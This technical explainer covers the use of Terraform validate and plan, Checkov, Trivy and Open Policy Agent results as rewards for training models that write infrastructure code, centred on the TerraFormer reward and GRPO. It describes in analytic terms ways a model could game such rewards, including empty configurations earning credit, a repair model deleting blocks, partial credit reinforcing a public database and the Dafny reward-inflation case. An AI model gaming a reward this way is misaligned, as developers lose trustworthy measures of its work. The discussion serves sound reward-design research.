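# Policy scanners and Terraform plans as rewards for models that write infrastructure code

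## How do Terraform, policy checks and rewards fit together?

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in text files, which a tool uses to build them. The older method is to click through a cloud company's web console, which works well enough for one server but leaves no dependable record of what someone clicked. Text files can go into version control, so a team can review a change before applying it, repeat the setup elsewhere and look up who changed what.

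Language models can now write these files from a request in plain English, and engineering teams already run several programs that can partly evaluate what the models write. Checkov and tfsec check a file for known security mistakes. Open Policy Agent checks it against rules that a team writes. Terraform, which builds the infrastructure, can work out in advance what a file would change. The results from these programs can serve as rewards for training a model, as feedback when a model revises its work, and as scores for comparing models. All three uses depend on how closely good results match good infrastructure, and the match is far from perfect.

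### A website, a server and a database

Suppose a company gives a model this request: host our public marketing website in a storage bucket, and set up an internal application server and a database on a private network. A bucket is a container for files in cloud storage. The model answers for Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its answer includes these lines:

```
provider "aws" {
  region = "us-west-1"
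}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "site" {
  bucket = "example-marketing-site"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "site" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.site.id
  block_public_policy     = false
  restrict_public_buckets = false
}

resource "aws_instance" "app" {
  ami           = "ami-abc123"
  instance_type = "t2.micro"
  subnet_id     = aws_subnet.private.id
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "records" {
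  engine               = "postgres"
  publicly_accessible  = false
  db_subnet_group_name = aws_db_subnet_group.private.name
  # size, credentials and backups go here
}
```

The complete answer would also declare the private network, the firewall rules, the bucket's website settings and a policy that lets anyone read its files. AWS blocks public access to new buckets by default, and the two `false` lines under the bucket turn that block off.

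All the files of this kind that belong together make up a *configuration*. Each section in curly brackets is a block, and each line inside it is an argument, which assigns a value to a name. The language exists mainly to declare *resources*, such as buckets, servers, databases and networks, according to the *Terraform Language Documentation* from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform. Every resource block has two labels. In `"aws_instance" "app"`, the first is the type, a virtual server on AWS, and the second is a name the file's author picks.

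A *provider* is the plugin that turns such blocks into calls to a cloud company's programming interface. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* counts more than 1,000 providers, and *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports that the AWS provider alone covers over 1,000 types of resource. Each type has its own argument names, and Terraform rejects a file that uses the wrong one. For example, a model might sensibly guess `public_access = false` for the database when the provider expects `publicly_accessible`.

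The language is declarative, so the file describes the end result and Terraform works out the steps. The order of the blocks makes no difference, because Terraform mostly infers the order of creation from references between them. For example, the expression `aws_subnet.private.id` in the server block refers to the identifier of a subnet, a slice of the private network, which another block declares. The server needs that value, so Terraform has to create the subnet first. Authors can also state a dependency explicitly with the `depends_on` argument.

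AWS assigns the subnet an identifier when it creates the subnet. Until then, Terraform uses a placeholder in its calculations, which HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* calls an *unknown value*. Any program that inspects the setup before then also gets the placeholder.

### From the file to the cloud

The configuration describes what should exist. Terraform keeps a separate record, called the *state*, of the real resources it manages and their last known settings. The state ties the block `aws_instance.app` to one particular machine with an identifier such as `i-abcd1234`. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and used tags on the cloud resources instead, but this quickly caused problems because many resources don't support tags.

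If someone deletes the database block from the file, Terraform will propose to destroy the database rather than just stop tracking it, because the state still lists the database and the configuration no longer does. This may surprise anyone used to ordinary code.

Turning Terraform code into running machines takes three commands. The first, `terraform validate`, checks syntax and internal consistency, including argument names and value types. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it does this without contacting the cloud or looking at the state. This check would catch the misnamed database argument.

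By default, `terraform plan` reads the current settings of any existing resources and uses them to update its view of the state. It then compares the configuration with that state and lists the actions that would make the real resources match the file. This list is the *plan*. For the company's request on an empty AWS account, the plan would contain only creations. If an older version of the database is already running on the account, the same file might produce an update, or the destruction of the old database and the creation of a new one. The command carries out none of these actions, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes it as a way to preview changes before committing to them.

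`terraform apply` carries out the plan. It normally waits for a person to approve first, though HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents an option that skips approval. Terraform can create resources in parallel if they don't depend on each other, such as the bucket and the server.

(OpenTofu, whose formation the Linux Foundation (2023) announced after HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence, is a community-driven fork that remains backward compatible with Terraform, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu*, a page of the foundation that hosts the project.)

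### Rules that a program can test

Terraform's `validate` and `plan` commands will both succeed on a database that the whole internet can reach, because neither checks whether the infrastructure is a good idea. Teams check this with *policy as code*, which means rules about infrastructure written so that a program can test them.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that takes structured data, such as a Terraform plan, and a set of rules in a language named Rego, and returns a decision. A worked example in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* gives points to each change in a plan according to how much damage it could do. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an auto-scaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100. A plan goes through automatically if its total is below 30 and it doesn't change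 access permissions. The sample plan creates one group and one server, so it scores 11 and passes. Adding two more groups would bring the total to 31, and a person would have to review the plan. The rule is crude, but a team can read it, argue about it and change it, and it spares reviewers the routine cases.

Rules like these come in two kinds that are easy to confuse, since both end in a pass or a fail.

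A *scanner* applies the same general library of security rules to every configuration it receives, whether for a bank's payroll system or a bakery's website. Checkov ships with more than 750 rules. The library can include a rule that storage buckets should block public access, which is good advice for nearly all buckets, but the marketing bucket would fail it.

An *intent policy* is a set of rules written for one request to test whether the configuration provides what that request asked for. For the company in the example, it might require a bucket that serves a website to the public, one application server, and a database with no public access. Each of the 186 tasks in Jouini's benchmark pairs a request with a reference solution and an intent policy written in Rego. *TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) compares such a policy to a unit test, a small program that checks whether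 a function does its job.

So the scanner's rule treats the same two `false` lines as a defect, while the intent policy requires them. The intent policy also catches omissions. If the model leaves out the database, a scanner has no database to check, but the intent policy fails. However, an intent policy checks only what its author wrote down, so a database without backups passes if the policy doesn't mention backups.

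### Why developers want automatic scores

Models get Terraform wrong often enough that their output needs checking. Jouini cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 solved 86.6% of a set of Python tasks but only 19.36% of the Terraform tasks in IaC-Eval, the benchmark his own is based on. Newer models do much better but still fail often. In his tests, GPT-5.4 passed 62.4% of the updated tasks on its first attempt, without documentation. The two Terraform figures come from different versions of the benchmark, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

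Human reviewers could check the configurations, but it would take a lot of time. Jana and colleagues cite an estimate that an experienced engineer needs about 100 minutes to write a moderately complex setup across several clouds. Reading one presumably takes less time, but their training set for writing configurations from scratch holds 151,771 examples. At five minutes each, checking one configuration per example would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Training usually requires several attempts at each request, and each attempt has to be checked.

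The obvious alternative is to run `terraform apply` and check the result. Jana and colleagues argue against this because deployment is far too slow, often needs credentials that the model doesn't have, and can't reliably confirm that the result is what the user wanted. For example, a database can start without errors and still not be the one the user asked for. A half-trained model with working credentials could also delete something valuable, expose it to the internet or run up a large bill. Using an empty throwaway account would limit the damage but wouldn't make deployment any faster.

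Some earlier research used a measure that is easier to compute, the similarity between the model's text and a reference answer. This works poorly for Terraform. Two files can describe identical infrastructure even if their blocks are in a different order and they use different names for the same resources. Changing `publicly_accessible = false` to `true` alters only one word but removes a safeguard between the company's records and the internet. A similarity score would drop for the harmless differences and barely change for the dangerous one.

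Scanners, plans and intent policies fall in between. They check what the configuration declares, or what Terraform would do with it, rather than how closely it resembles another file. They do this without building any infrastructure or needing a person to review each answer.

### From a verdict to a reward

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its outputs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request yields different configurations on different tries. A program scores each configuration, and that score is the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make higher-scored configurations more likely and lower-scored ones less likely. Training repeats this process over thousands of requests.

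Suppose the model makes four attempts at the company's request. One misspells an argument, one leaves out the database, one puts the database on the public internet, and one gets everything right. If the reward is 1 for passing the intent policy and 0 for failing it, the four rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A common method compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The fourth attempt is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below, so training pushes the model towards the choices it made in the fourth. The algorithm doesn't need a correct answer to copy, as long as a program can score good attempts higher than bad ones.

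But if all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that request. This happens often when tasks are hard and the model is weak. Jana and colleagues object to real deployment partly for this reason, since it returns only success or failure. Their system, TerraFormer, runs validate, plan and an OPA policy check, then converts the error reports into finer-grained rewards, so that a configuration can earn partial credit.

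The same verdicts are also useful without training. In a *feedback loop*, a program sends the model the error messages with a request for a revision, and the model's weights don't change. Researchers can also count passes to get a test score. Jouini's main measure is the share of tasks in which the first configuration passes validate, plan and the intent policy.

Training raises whatever number is used as the reward, so it matters a great deal how that number is computed. Suppose the developers replace the intent policy with a scanner and reward the share of checks that each configuration passes. A fifth attempt, identical to the correct one except that it locks the marketing bucket, would score higher because it passes the rule about public access, which the correct one fails. Training would then make locked buckets more likely, and visitors to the company's website would get an error page.

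## What does each tool examine, and what does a pass mean?

Teams that check Terraform automatically usually run the fastest test first, so they catch errors like a missing bracket before contacting the cloud account. The usual order is `terraform validate`, `terraform plan`, a scanner and then Open Policy Agent. Each examines a different input, and a pass applies only to that input.

### terraform validate

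`terraform validate` reads the configuration and the provider plugins it uses, which must already be on disk. Each plugin's schema lists its resource types and the arguments each type accepts. The command parses the files, compares every block with the schema, and checks that each reference points to something the configuration declares.

The lines shown earlier for the company's website would fail if saved as they are. The server refers to `aws_subnet.private`, which they don't declare, and the database has only a comment where the AWS provider requires a size.

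With the `-json` option, the command prints a true-or-false result, the number of errors and a list of diagnostics. Each diagnostic has a short summary and usually the file, line and column of the problem, which is useful in a feedback loop. The list includes warnings, but a configuration with only warnings still counts as valid. HashiCorp cautions that Terraform can hit an error before validation begins and print something other than JSON. A training program that always expects JSON would crash on some of the worst configurations instead of scoring them as failures.

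A pass indicates that Terraform can read the configuration, that its argument names and value types fit the installed provider, and that its references point to things it declares. The result doesn't depend on the values the user later supplies for variables or on what already exists in the account, so it is weak evidence about any particular deployment. For example, the server's image identifier, `ami-abc123`, passes whether or not AWS has such an image, because the schema only requires text.

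### terraform plan

`terraform plan` repeats the validation and then works out what the configuration would do in one particular account. It needs the state, the variable values and, normally, credentials.

Terraform then turns the references between blocks into a dependency graph, which sets the order in which it creates resources. If two resources each need a value from the other, no order works and Terraform stops with an error.

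For each resource, Terraform evaluates the expressions and passes the results to the provider, which fills in defaults and marks as unknown the many values that only AWS can supply. In Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial, the sample configuration sets two arguments on a server. The resulting plan lists 14 settings for that server, most of them empty, and marks another 28 as unknown.

The command prints a summary for people and can also save a plan file, which `terraform show -json` converts into structured data. Suppose the company's bucket already exists with public access blocked, and the new configuration opens it and adds the server. A shortened version of the plan would look like this:

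```
"resource_changes": [
  {
    "address": "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block.site",
    "type": "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block",
    "change": {
      "actions": ["update"],
      "before": { "block_public_policy": true,
                  "restrict_public_buckets": true },
      "after":  { "block_public_policy": false,
                  "restrict_public_buckets": false },
      "after_unknown": {}
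    }
  },
  {
    "address": "aws_instance.app",
    "type": "aws_instance",
    "change": {
      "actions": ["create"],
      "before": null,
      "after": { "ami": "ami-abc123",
                 "instance_type": "t2.micro" },
      "after_unknown": { "id": true,
                         "subnet_id": true,
                         "associate_public_ip_address": true }
    }
  }
]
```

Each entry under `resource_changes` describes one resource. `before` holds its current settings and `after` holds the planned ones, so the first entry shows that this plan would open the bucket to the public. The server doesn't exist yet, so its `before` is null. A `true` under `after_unknown` marks a value that Terraform can't determine yet, so `"associate_public_ip_address": true` means that the server may or may not get a public address.

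The `actions` field is a list because replacing a resource takes two steps. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* allows both `["delete", "create"]` and `["create", "delete"]`, depending on which step comes first, so a program can find every deletion by checking the list for `delete`. Some entries also include a reason, such as `delete_because_no_resource_config` when someone removes the database block from the file.

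The JSON also has a `planned_values` section, which lists the expected end result. It leaves out unknown values or sets them to null, so a program reading it can't tell a value that AWS will decide later from one that nobody set. HashiCorp directs anyone who needs to distinguish them to the more detailed sections.

A failed plan can also produce JSON. An `errored` flag marks the failure, but the file may still list the actions Terraform worked out before it stopped. A scoring program that counts the listed resources and ignores the flag would give credit for a plan that Terraform can't apply.

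A successful plan indicates that Terraform found a set of changes to move the current state towards the configuration, given the variables and provider version. Applying those changes can still fail, for instance because bucket names must be unique across AWS customers and another company may already own `example-marketing-site`. A plan can also succeed whether it would create a database or delete one.

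### Checkov

Checkov accepts either Terraform source files or plan JSON, so it can run before or after the plan. It parses source files itself, without provider plugins or credentials, so it is quick but can report on a configuration that Terraform would reject.

The simplest checks read the attributes of one resource. Checkov's *Python Custom Policies* describes such a check as a short Python function that receives the resource's settings and returns a pass or a fail. Other checks, written in YAML, a plain-text data format, can also test how resources connect. To test connections, Checkov builds a graph of the resources in the configuration and looks for a link that should or shouldn't be there.

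Checkov's *Contributing YAML-based Custom Policies* gives an example of a graph check, `CKV2_AWS_9`, which tests whether AWS Backup covers virtual disks. The disk's own block contains nothing about backups, so the check looks for a connection between the disk and a backup selection, the resource that lists what AWS should back up. Checks like this can find only the connection patterns that someone anticipated and wrote down.

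The check `CKV_AWS_20` fails buckets whose access control list (ACL) lets everyone read them. A pass doesn't rule out public access, because a bucket policy can also open a bucket to the public. According to Prowler's documentation of the same rule, the relevant setting is the `acl` argument, either on the bucket or on a separate `aws_s3_bucket_acl` resource, and the fix is to change `public-read` to `private`.

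For the marketing website, Checkov checks whether an ACL makes the bucket `aws_s3_bucket.site` public. The configuration has no such ACL, so the check passes. The pass is correct, but it means only that no ACL makes the bucket public. Anyone on the internet can still read the bucket because its policy allows it. A separate check on the public access block fails because of the two `false` lines, so one scan can contain a pass and a fail that both seem to be about whether the same bucket is public.

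#### Source files or a plan

*Shifting Cloud Security Left* (2023), a comparison of scanning tools, notes that scanning source files is fast and needs neither the state nor contact with a cloud service. Scanning a plan takes longer but gives Checkov values that Terraform has already worked out. A plan can also show changes. Checkov's documentation includes a custom check that fails if the plan would delete a stored secret. That check wouldn't work on source files, because a deleted block is missing from them.

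The plan loses some information too. Terraform omits the `lifecycle` block, which can forbid the destruction of a resource, from the plan file, so Checkov ignores four checks that read it. The input format can therefore change both the number of checks that apply to a configuration and the scanner pass share. The plan also lacks some links between resources, such as those that run through local values (named expressions that several blocks can share). The `--deep-analysis` option restores these links by combining the plan's graph with the graph of the source files.

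Plans can contain passwords and other secrets that weren't in the source files, so Checkov's documentation advises scanning them only in a secure pipeline. The same caution should apply to a training system that stores plans or shows them to a model.

#### Skipping a check

General rules have exceptions, and Checkov lets the author of a configuration record them in the file. The check `CKV_AWS_21` requires versioning, which keeps old copies of the files in a bucket. The marketing bucket doesn't have it, but the company might not care if the website's files are already in version control. A comment inside the block turns off that check for that bucket:

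```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "site" {
  #checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_21:Website files are in version control
  bucket = "example-marketing-site"
}
```

In a Checkov suppression comment, the text after the last colon is the author's reason, which a reviewer can read and challenge. Checkov's *Suppressing and Skipping Policies* also describes how to choose the checks for a whole run. Trivy's suppression comments begin with `trivy:ignore`.

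This is an ordinary and useful feature. Without it, people would have to read past the same irrelevant failures on every scan, and they'd probably start ignoring the real ones. But the comment only lowers the number of failed checks in the report by one, without changing the bucket.

Plan JSON contains no comments, so a check that a comment skips in the source scan can fail when Checkov scans the plan. The `--repo-root-for-plan-enrichment` option points Checkov to the original files so that it can apply their skip comments.

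A clean Checkov scan means that none of the checks it ran found a violation in the input it received. It doesn't rule out mistakes that Checkov has no check for, and for any skipped check it reflects only the author's opinion.

### tfsec and Trivy

Research papers and tutorials often mention tfsec, but its development has moved to Trivy. tfsec began as an independent scanner for Terraform. Aqua Security, a cloud security company, acquired it and promised to build it into Trivy, its general scanner for code and container images, while keeping tfsec as a standalone project.

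Aqua later encouraged tfsec users to switch to Trivy, which it described as having the same Terraform scanning engine. Its notice, reproduced in Kali Linux Tutorials' *tfsec*, keeps tfsec available "for the time being" but directs engineering attention to Trivy. According to Aqua Security's *defsec*, the code of defsec, the library behind tfsec's rules, is now fully part of Trivy. Aqua archived the separate defsec repository on 23 January 2025.

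The tfsec program still works. Cankurt, in *tfsec vs Trivy*, reports that its repository receives dependency updates but no new checks, and that the old rule names map to Trivy's. This is a third-party account, but it is consistent with Aqua's notices. A tfsec pass in 2026 therefore means that the configuration satisfies an ageing set of rules, which may lack checks for newer AWS features.

That has some benefit for research, because a fixed set of rules will give the same file the same score next year. Trivy's rules can change between releases. Aqua Security's *Moving towards configuration scanning with Trivy* lists them as built into the program and also updated through an online registry, whereas tfsec's are only built in. Anyone using Trivy to score models over several months would need to pin the versions of both the rules and the program.

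Trivy searches a directory for Terraform files, works out variables and other expressions where it can, and compares the results with its rules. It can also scan a saved plan. Its report lists each finding with a severity, such as high or low. When it scans source files, it doesn't query the provider, so values that Terraform would have to fetch from AWS stay unknown. Trivy's *Terraform* page warns that this can cause false alarms and missed problems.

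Trivy can miss serious problems. Suppose a configuration looks up in AWS whether a database should be public, and uses Terraform's `try` function to fall back on `false` if the lookup fails. Trivy can't do the lookup, so it may use the fallback and treat the database as private. Terraform does the lookup during the plan and may get `true`, which would make the database public.

Trivy also downloads any *modules* (reusable packages of Terraform code) that a configuration takes from elsewhere. The configuration's author can give any address for a module. According to Trivy's documentation, scanning an untrusted configuration can therefore send requests to hosts the author chose, including internal services that hold cloud credentials. No command-line option turns the downloads off. Model-written configurations are untrusted, so the machine that runs Trivy during training should be able to reach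 only the module sources its owners trust.

A clean Trivy scan means much the same as a clean Checkov scan, except that it applies to Trivy's rules and the values Trivy could resolve.

### Why two scanners can disagree about one file

Some Trivy and Checkov rules are nearly the same. Aqua Security's *S3 Buckets not publicly accessible through ACL* describes a Trivy rule, `AWS-0092`, that covers much the same mistake as Checkov's `CKV_AWS_20`. Aqua and Palo Alto Networks, whose Prisma Cloud business maintains Checkov, both rate the problem as high severity. But different teams write the two libraries, so either team can include a rule that the other considers unnecessary, or use four checks where the other uses one.

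Many teams block a change only if a scanner finds a serious problem, so Trivy gives each finding a severity. According to Prisma Cloud's repository page for the project, *checkov*, Checkov can filter by severity only for users with a key to the company's commercial platform. Without the key, a failed check for versioning on a website's bucket counts as much as a failed check for a public database.

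The tools also treat modules differently. Suppose the model builds the marketing bucket with a public module instead of writing the blocks itself. Trivy downloads the module and by default reports the problems it finds inside. Checkov doesn't download outside modules unless the user turns that on, so it may examine only the few lines that call the module. Trivy could then report several problems in a file that Checkov passes, even though both scanners are working correctly.

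Scanning a plan reduces this gap because the plan lists the resources inside modules, but it can create others. For example, one block might create several buckets with `for_each`, Terraform's way of repeating a block, while another gives each bucket an ACL. The plan doesn't record which bucket attribute the ACL refers to, so according to Trivy's documentation, the scanner may fail to connect the two, even though the connection is visible in the source.

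A score from Checkov or Trivy depends on the tool, its version, its settings and whether it scanned the source or the plan. The two can therefore disagree even when both are working correctly, and a configuration that passes both may still be unsafe.

### Open Policy Agent

Unlike the scanners, OPA has no built-in rules about cloud security. Its input is normally the plan JSON, but a team can add other data for the rules to use, such as the name of the person making the change.

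A Rego rule lists conditions. OPA searches the data for a combination of values that makes all of them true. Suppose the company wants to reject any server with a public internet address:

```
package company.servers

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_instance"
  r.change.after.associate_public_ip_address == true
  msg := sprintf("%s gets a public address", [r.address])
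}
```

The rule builds a set of complaints called `deny`. Its first condition takes an entry from the plan's list of changes and names it `r`. In the plan above, OPA tries the bucket's public access block and skips it because its type isn't `aws_instance`. It then tries the server, whose type matches.

If the model had written `associate_public_ip_address = true` for the server, the third condition would hold as well. The last line would produce the message "aws_instance.app gets a public address", OPA would add it to `deny`, and the pipeline would find it there and reject the plan. Styra's *Policy-based Infrastructure Guardrails with Terraform and OPA* uses the same pattern for buckets but adds a condition that limits the rule to creations and updates, because deleting a public bucket poses little risk.

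#### When the field is missing

In the running example, the model's code doesn't set the public address field, so the field isn't in `after`. It appears only under `after_unknown`, because its value depends on the subnet's settings. The third condition has no value to compare with `true`, so its result is *undefined* and the condition doesn't hold. OPA adds nothing to `deny`, and the plan passes even though the server might get a public address.

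A careful author might try to fix this by changing the condition to `!= false`, hoping to catch anything other than an explicit `false`. It doesn't work. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* states that comparisons with undefined values are themselves undefined, including those that use `!=`. This version does work:

```
not r.change.after.associate_public_ip_address == false
```

In Rego, `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so the rule now rejects every server unless the plan explicitly shows `false`. This is safer, but the rule also rejects a harmless server on a private subnet if the model left the line out. The rule's author has to decide whether rejecting safe servers is worse than passing unsafe ones.

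The outcome also depends on whether a rule looks for a violation or for evidence of compliance. A `deny` rule passes when data is missing, but a rule that approves a plan only if `associate_public_ip_address` is `false` would fail if that field were missing. Two policies with the same purpose can therefore produce opposite results on the same plan.

A rule can even miss a violation because of its own error message. If the message uses `sprintf` to include the server's name tag and the server has no tags, `sprintf` gets an undefined value and the whole rule produces nothing, although its earlier conditions held. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer way of building messages, which inserts the text `<undefined>` so that the violation is still reported.

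#### Rules that mean less than they seem to

Other mistakes come from how Rego handles lists. Suppose the request calls for two private databases, and the policy approves the plan if some database has `publicly_accessible` set to `false`. A plan with one private database and one open to the internet would pass. The policy's author needs the keyword `every`, which requires the condition to hold for each item. But `every` is also true of an empty list, so a plan with no databases would pass. A good intent policy has to check that the databases exist and that each one is private.

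A readable rule can easily have gaps. For example, Open Policy Agent's tutorial includes a scoring policy that automatically approves low-risk plans. It's supposed to stop any plan that changes access permissions, which AWS manages through a service called IAM. The code looks for resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role` and `aws_iam_policy`, so the comparison never succeeds. The risk score doesn't catch these changes either, because it counts only servers and auto-scaling groups. The policy would give a score of zero to a plan that creates a new administrator and deletes the company's database, and would approve it.

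The policy is only a teaching example, and a team could fix both gaps in a few minutes once it noticed them. But they are easy to miss, because the policy gives sensible answers on the tutorial's two plans. Anyone who writes an intent policy for a benchmark or a reward faces the same problem. The best way to find such gaps is probably to test each policy on plans that should fail.

Besides unknown values, plan JSON may also be missing the results of some function calls and parts of *dynamic blocks*, which generate repeated settings from a list. Open Policy Agent's documentation warns of these gaps and advises checking that the information is there before writing a rule about it.

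A pass from OPA is evidence that the supplied data satisfied the supplied rules as written. That evidence is weak if the rules are carelessly written, but a pass against a carefully written intent policy can be the strongest evidence any of these tools gives.

The table below lists which questions each tool can answer.

| Tool | Does it parse? | Can it be planned? | Does it break a general rule? | Does it meet the request? |
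|---|---|---|---|---|
| `terraform validate` | Yes, and it also checks names, types and references | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| `terraform plan` | Yes, because it validates first | Yes, for one account, state and set of variables | No answer | No answer, but it lists the changes for a person or policy to check |
| Checkov | Only by its own parser | No answer | Yes, for the checks that ran | Only if someone writes custom checks |
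| tfsec | Only by its own parser | No answer | Yes, for a library that gets no new checks | Only if someone writes custom checks |
| Trivy | Only by its own parser | No answer | Yes, for the current version of its library | Only if someone writes custom checks |
| Open Policy Agent | No answer, because it needs JSON as input | No answer, because someone has to make the plan first | Only if someone writes the rule | Yes, as far as the intent policy covers the request |

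## How do tool results become a training reward, and what has training on them achieved?

A training algorithm needs one number for each configuration, but the tools produce error messages, lists of changes and failed checks. Whoever sets up the training has to decide how to score each result, for example whether a configuration that plans successfully but lacks the required database should score higher than a complete one that fails because of a typo.

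The most detailed public example is TerraFormer, which Jana and colleagues at AWS and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained with `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and Open Policy Agent. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering.

Training started from the 3-billion-weight and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for programming. First, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce good configurations from a dataset. Reinforcement learning then scores configurations that the model writes itself. Both stages need many requests with matching configurations, and companies rarely publish their own.

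### Turning public code into training examples

The team started with TerraDS, a collection of Terraform code from 62,406 public GitHub repositories. Much of the code didn't work, so they ran each broken file through Terraform and sent the error message to a large commercial model, which tried to fix the file. They repeated this for up to five rounds, first with `validate` and then with `plan`.

| Stage | Configurations left |
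|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 279,410 |
| Written for AWS | 117,520 |
| Pass `validate`, after repair if necessary | 101,751 |
| Duplicates removed | 97,645 |
| Pass `plan`, after repair if necessary | 89,843 |
| Have an intent policy that they satisfy | 63,576 |

More than half of the files that passed `validate` had needed repair. The instructions let the model add or remove whole blocks, so it could "fix" a broken database by deleting it. This does less harm here than it would in a customer's code, because the team generated the request afterwards from the repaired file, so a deleted database would be missing from both the request and the file. But the examples partly reflect how a commercial model writes Terraform, rather than how engineers do.

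The commercial model also wrote the requests, and a judge model compared each one with its configuration. The commercial model then wrote an intent policy in Rego for each configuration. To avoid trivial policies, the team told it to cover every element that the request mentioned. If the configuration failed its own policy, the model revised the policy for up to five rounds until the configuration passed. This worked for about 71% of the configurations.

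This procedure guarantees that the policy accepts the reference configuration, but not that it rejects bad configurations, since a policy that accepts everything would pass on the first try. Jana and colleagues don't report testing the policies on configurations that should fail.

The model then wrote alternative configurations that satisfy the same policies, because a request usually has many good answers. The resulting dataset, TF-Gen, has 152,475 examples, and 83% of its training examples have a policy. The other 17% can be used for imitation training but not for the policy part of a reward.

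A second dataset, TF-Mutn, covers changes to existing code, which is probably closer to most engineers' daily work. Each of its 52,516 examples contains a working configuration, a request to change it and the changed version. About a fifth are small edits such as a new tag, and a similar share are substantial redesigns.

The repair loops cost about $15,000. The team estimates that doing the same work by hand would have cost nearly $5 million, at half an hour per example and $50 an hour.

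The team held back 704 examples from TF-Gen and 740 from TF-Mutn for testing. These came from repositories with only one module, so the training data couldn't contain a closely related module from the same project.

### Do the policies match the requests?

Since a model wrote both the requests and the policies, Jana and colleagues asked people with cloud expertise to check 100 examples from each dataset. The raters judged how well the policy captured the request and how well the configuration carried it out, choosing "Significant", "Moderate" or "Slight" for each. For TF-Gen, 91% of the policy ratings and 96% of the configuration ratings were "Significant". For TF-Mutn, the figures were 96% and 99%. Three raters also scored the same 25 examples from each dataset and mostly agreed.

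These results are good, but with only 100 examples, the true share for TF-Gen policies could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. If 91% is right, more than 11,000 of the roughly 126,000 training examples with policies have one that captures the request only moderately or slightly.

The raters also judged the policies by reading them, which is a weak way to find mistakes in Rego. A rater could easily give full marks to a rule that never matches anything, like the OPA tutorial's check on access permissions.

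### What the supervised stage can't teach

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the reference configuration one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

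This is a quick way to learn argument names, but like the similarity scores, it penalises harmless differences such as a different bucket name. The alternative configurations help a little, since the model sees more than one answer to some requests. Reinforcement learning removes the comparison and scores the configuration on its results in `validate`, `plan` and the policy check.

### The reward

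TerraFormer's reward has three levels:

```
validate fails:                 0
validate passes, plan fails:    0.5
plan succeeds:                  1 + (policy rules passed / policy rules in total)
```

Suppose the intent policy for the company's request has five rules: the bucket serves a website, anyone can read the bucket, there is one application server, there is a database, and no database is public. The model makes four attempts.

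Attempt A misspells an argument and scores 0. Attempt B uses valid names but looks up a server image that AWS doesn't have, so the plan fails and the attempt scores 0.5. Attempt C produces a plan, but it makes the database public and omits both the website settings and the policy that lets visitors in, so it passes two of the five rules and scores 1.4. Attempt D passes all five and scores 2.

The levels matter because full success is rare. After the supervised stage, the 14-billion-parameter model passed every rule on only 11.93% of the TF-Gen test. If each request had that same chance of success, a group of four attempts would contain no success about 60% of the time. The real share would be higher because failures cluster on hard requests. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model would learn nothing from those groups. But the same model produced a successful plan 57% of the time, so with levels,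 many groups without a full success would still contain attempts with different rewards.

Partial credit also has drawbacks. Every rule counts equally, so attempt C loses 0.2 points for exposing the database to the internet, the same penalty as for forgetting the website settings, though few engineers would consider those mistakes equally serious.

The reward can also favour configurations that do too little. An empty configuration passes `validate` and produces a successful plan with no changes, so it gets at least 1 point, while attempt B, which is nearly complete but has one bad lookup, gets 0.5. The policy part of the reward discourages this, since most rules should fail on an empty plan. In the results below, the number of fully correct configurations rose, which suggests that TerraFormer didn't learn to write too little.

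But the average reward alone couldn't have settled that. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem with Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. The reward included partial credit for programs that built but failed verification. The model quickly learned to score higher, but according to the paper, this alone doesn't establish that it got better at writing verified programs.

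For ordinary code, the last level can be running the program against test cases. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, from checking the output's format to running such tests. Running a Terraform configuration means building the infrastructure, so TerraFormer stops at the plan and relies on the policy check.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

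TerraFormer uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the common method introduced earlier that compares each attempt with the others in its group. (The "policy" in the name is the model being trained and has nothing to do with Rego.) The average reward of the four attempts is (0 + 0.5 + 1.4 + 2) / 4 = 0.975. Subtracting it from each reward gives the *advantage*:

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
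|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misspelled argument | 0 | −0.975 |
| B | Valid, but the plan fails | 0.5 | −0.475 |
| C | Plan succeeds, 2 of 5 rules pass | 1.4 | +0.425 |
| D | Plan succeeds, all 5 rules pass | 2.0 | +1.025 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards C and D and away from A and B. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the spread of the rewards, but TerraFormer's formula only subtracts the average.

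Attempt C has a positive advantage even though it puts the company's records on the internet. The algorithm has no information about which lines earned the points, so it reinforces the whole file, including `publicly_accessible = true`. Attempt D sets that argument to `false` and has a larger advantage, so on balance this group pushes the model towards a private database. A group with C but without D would push it towards a public one.

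This should correct itself as the model improves. If a later group scores 1.4, 1.8, 2 and 2, the average is 1.8, and a configuration like C now has an advantage of −0.4.

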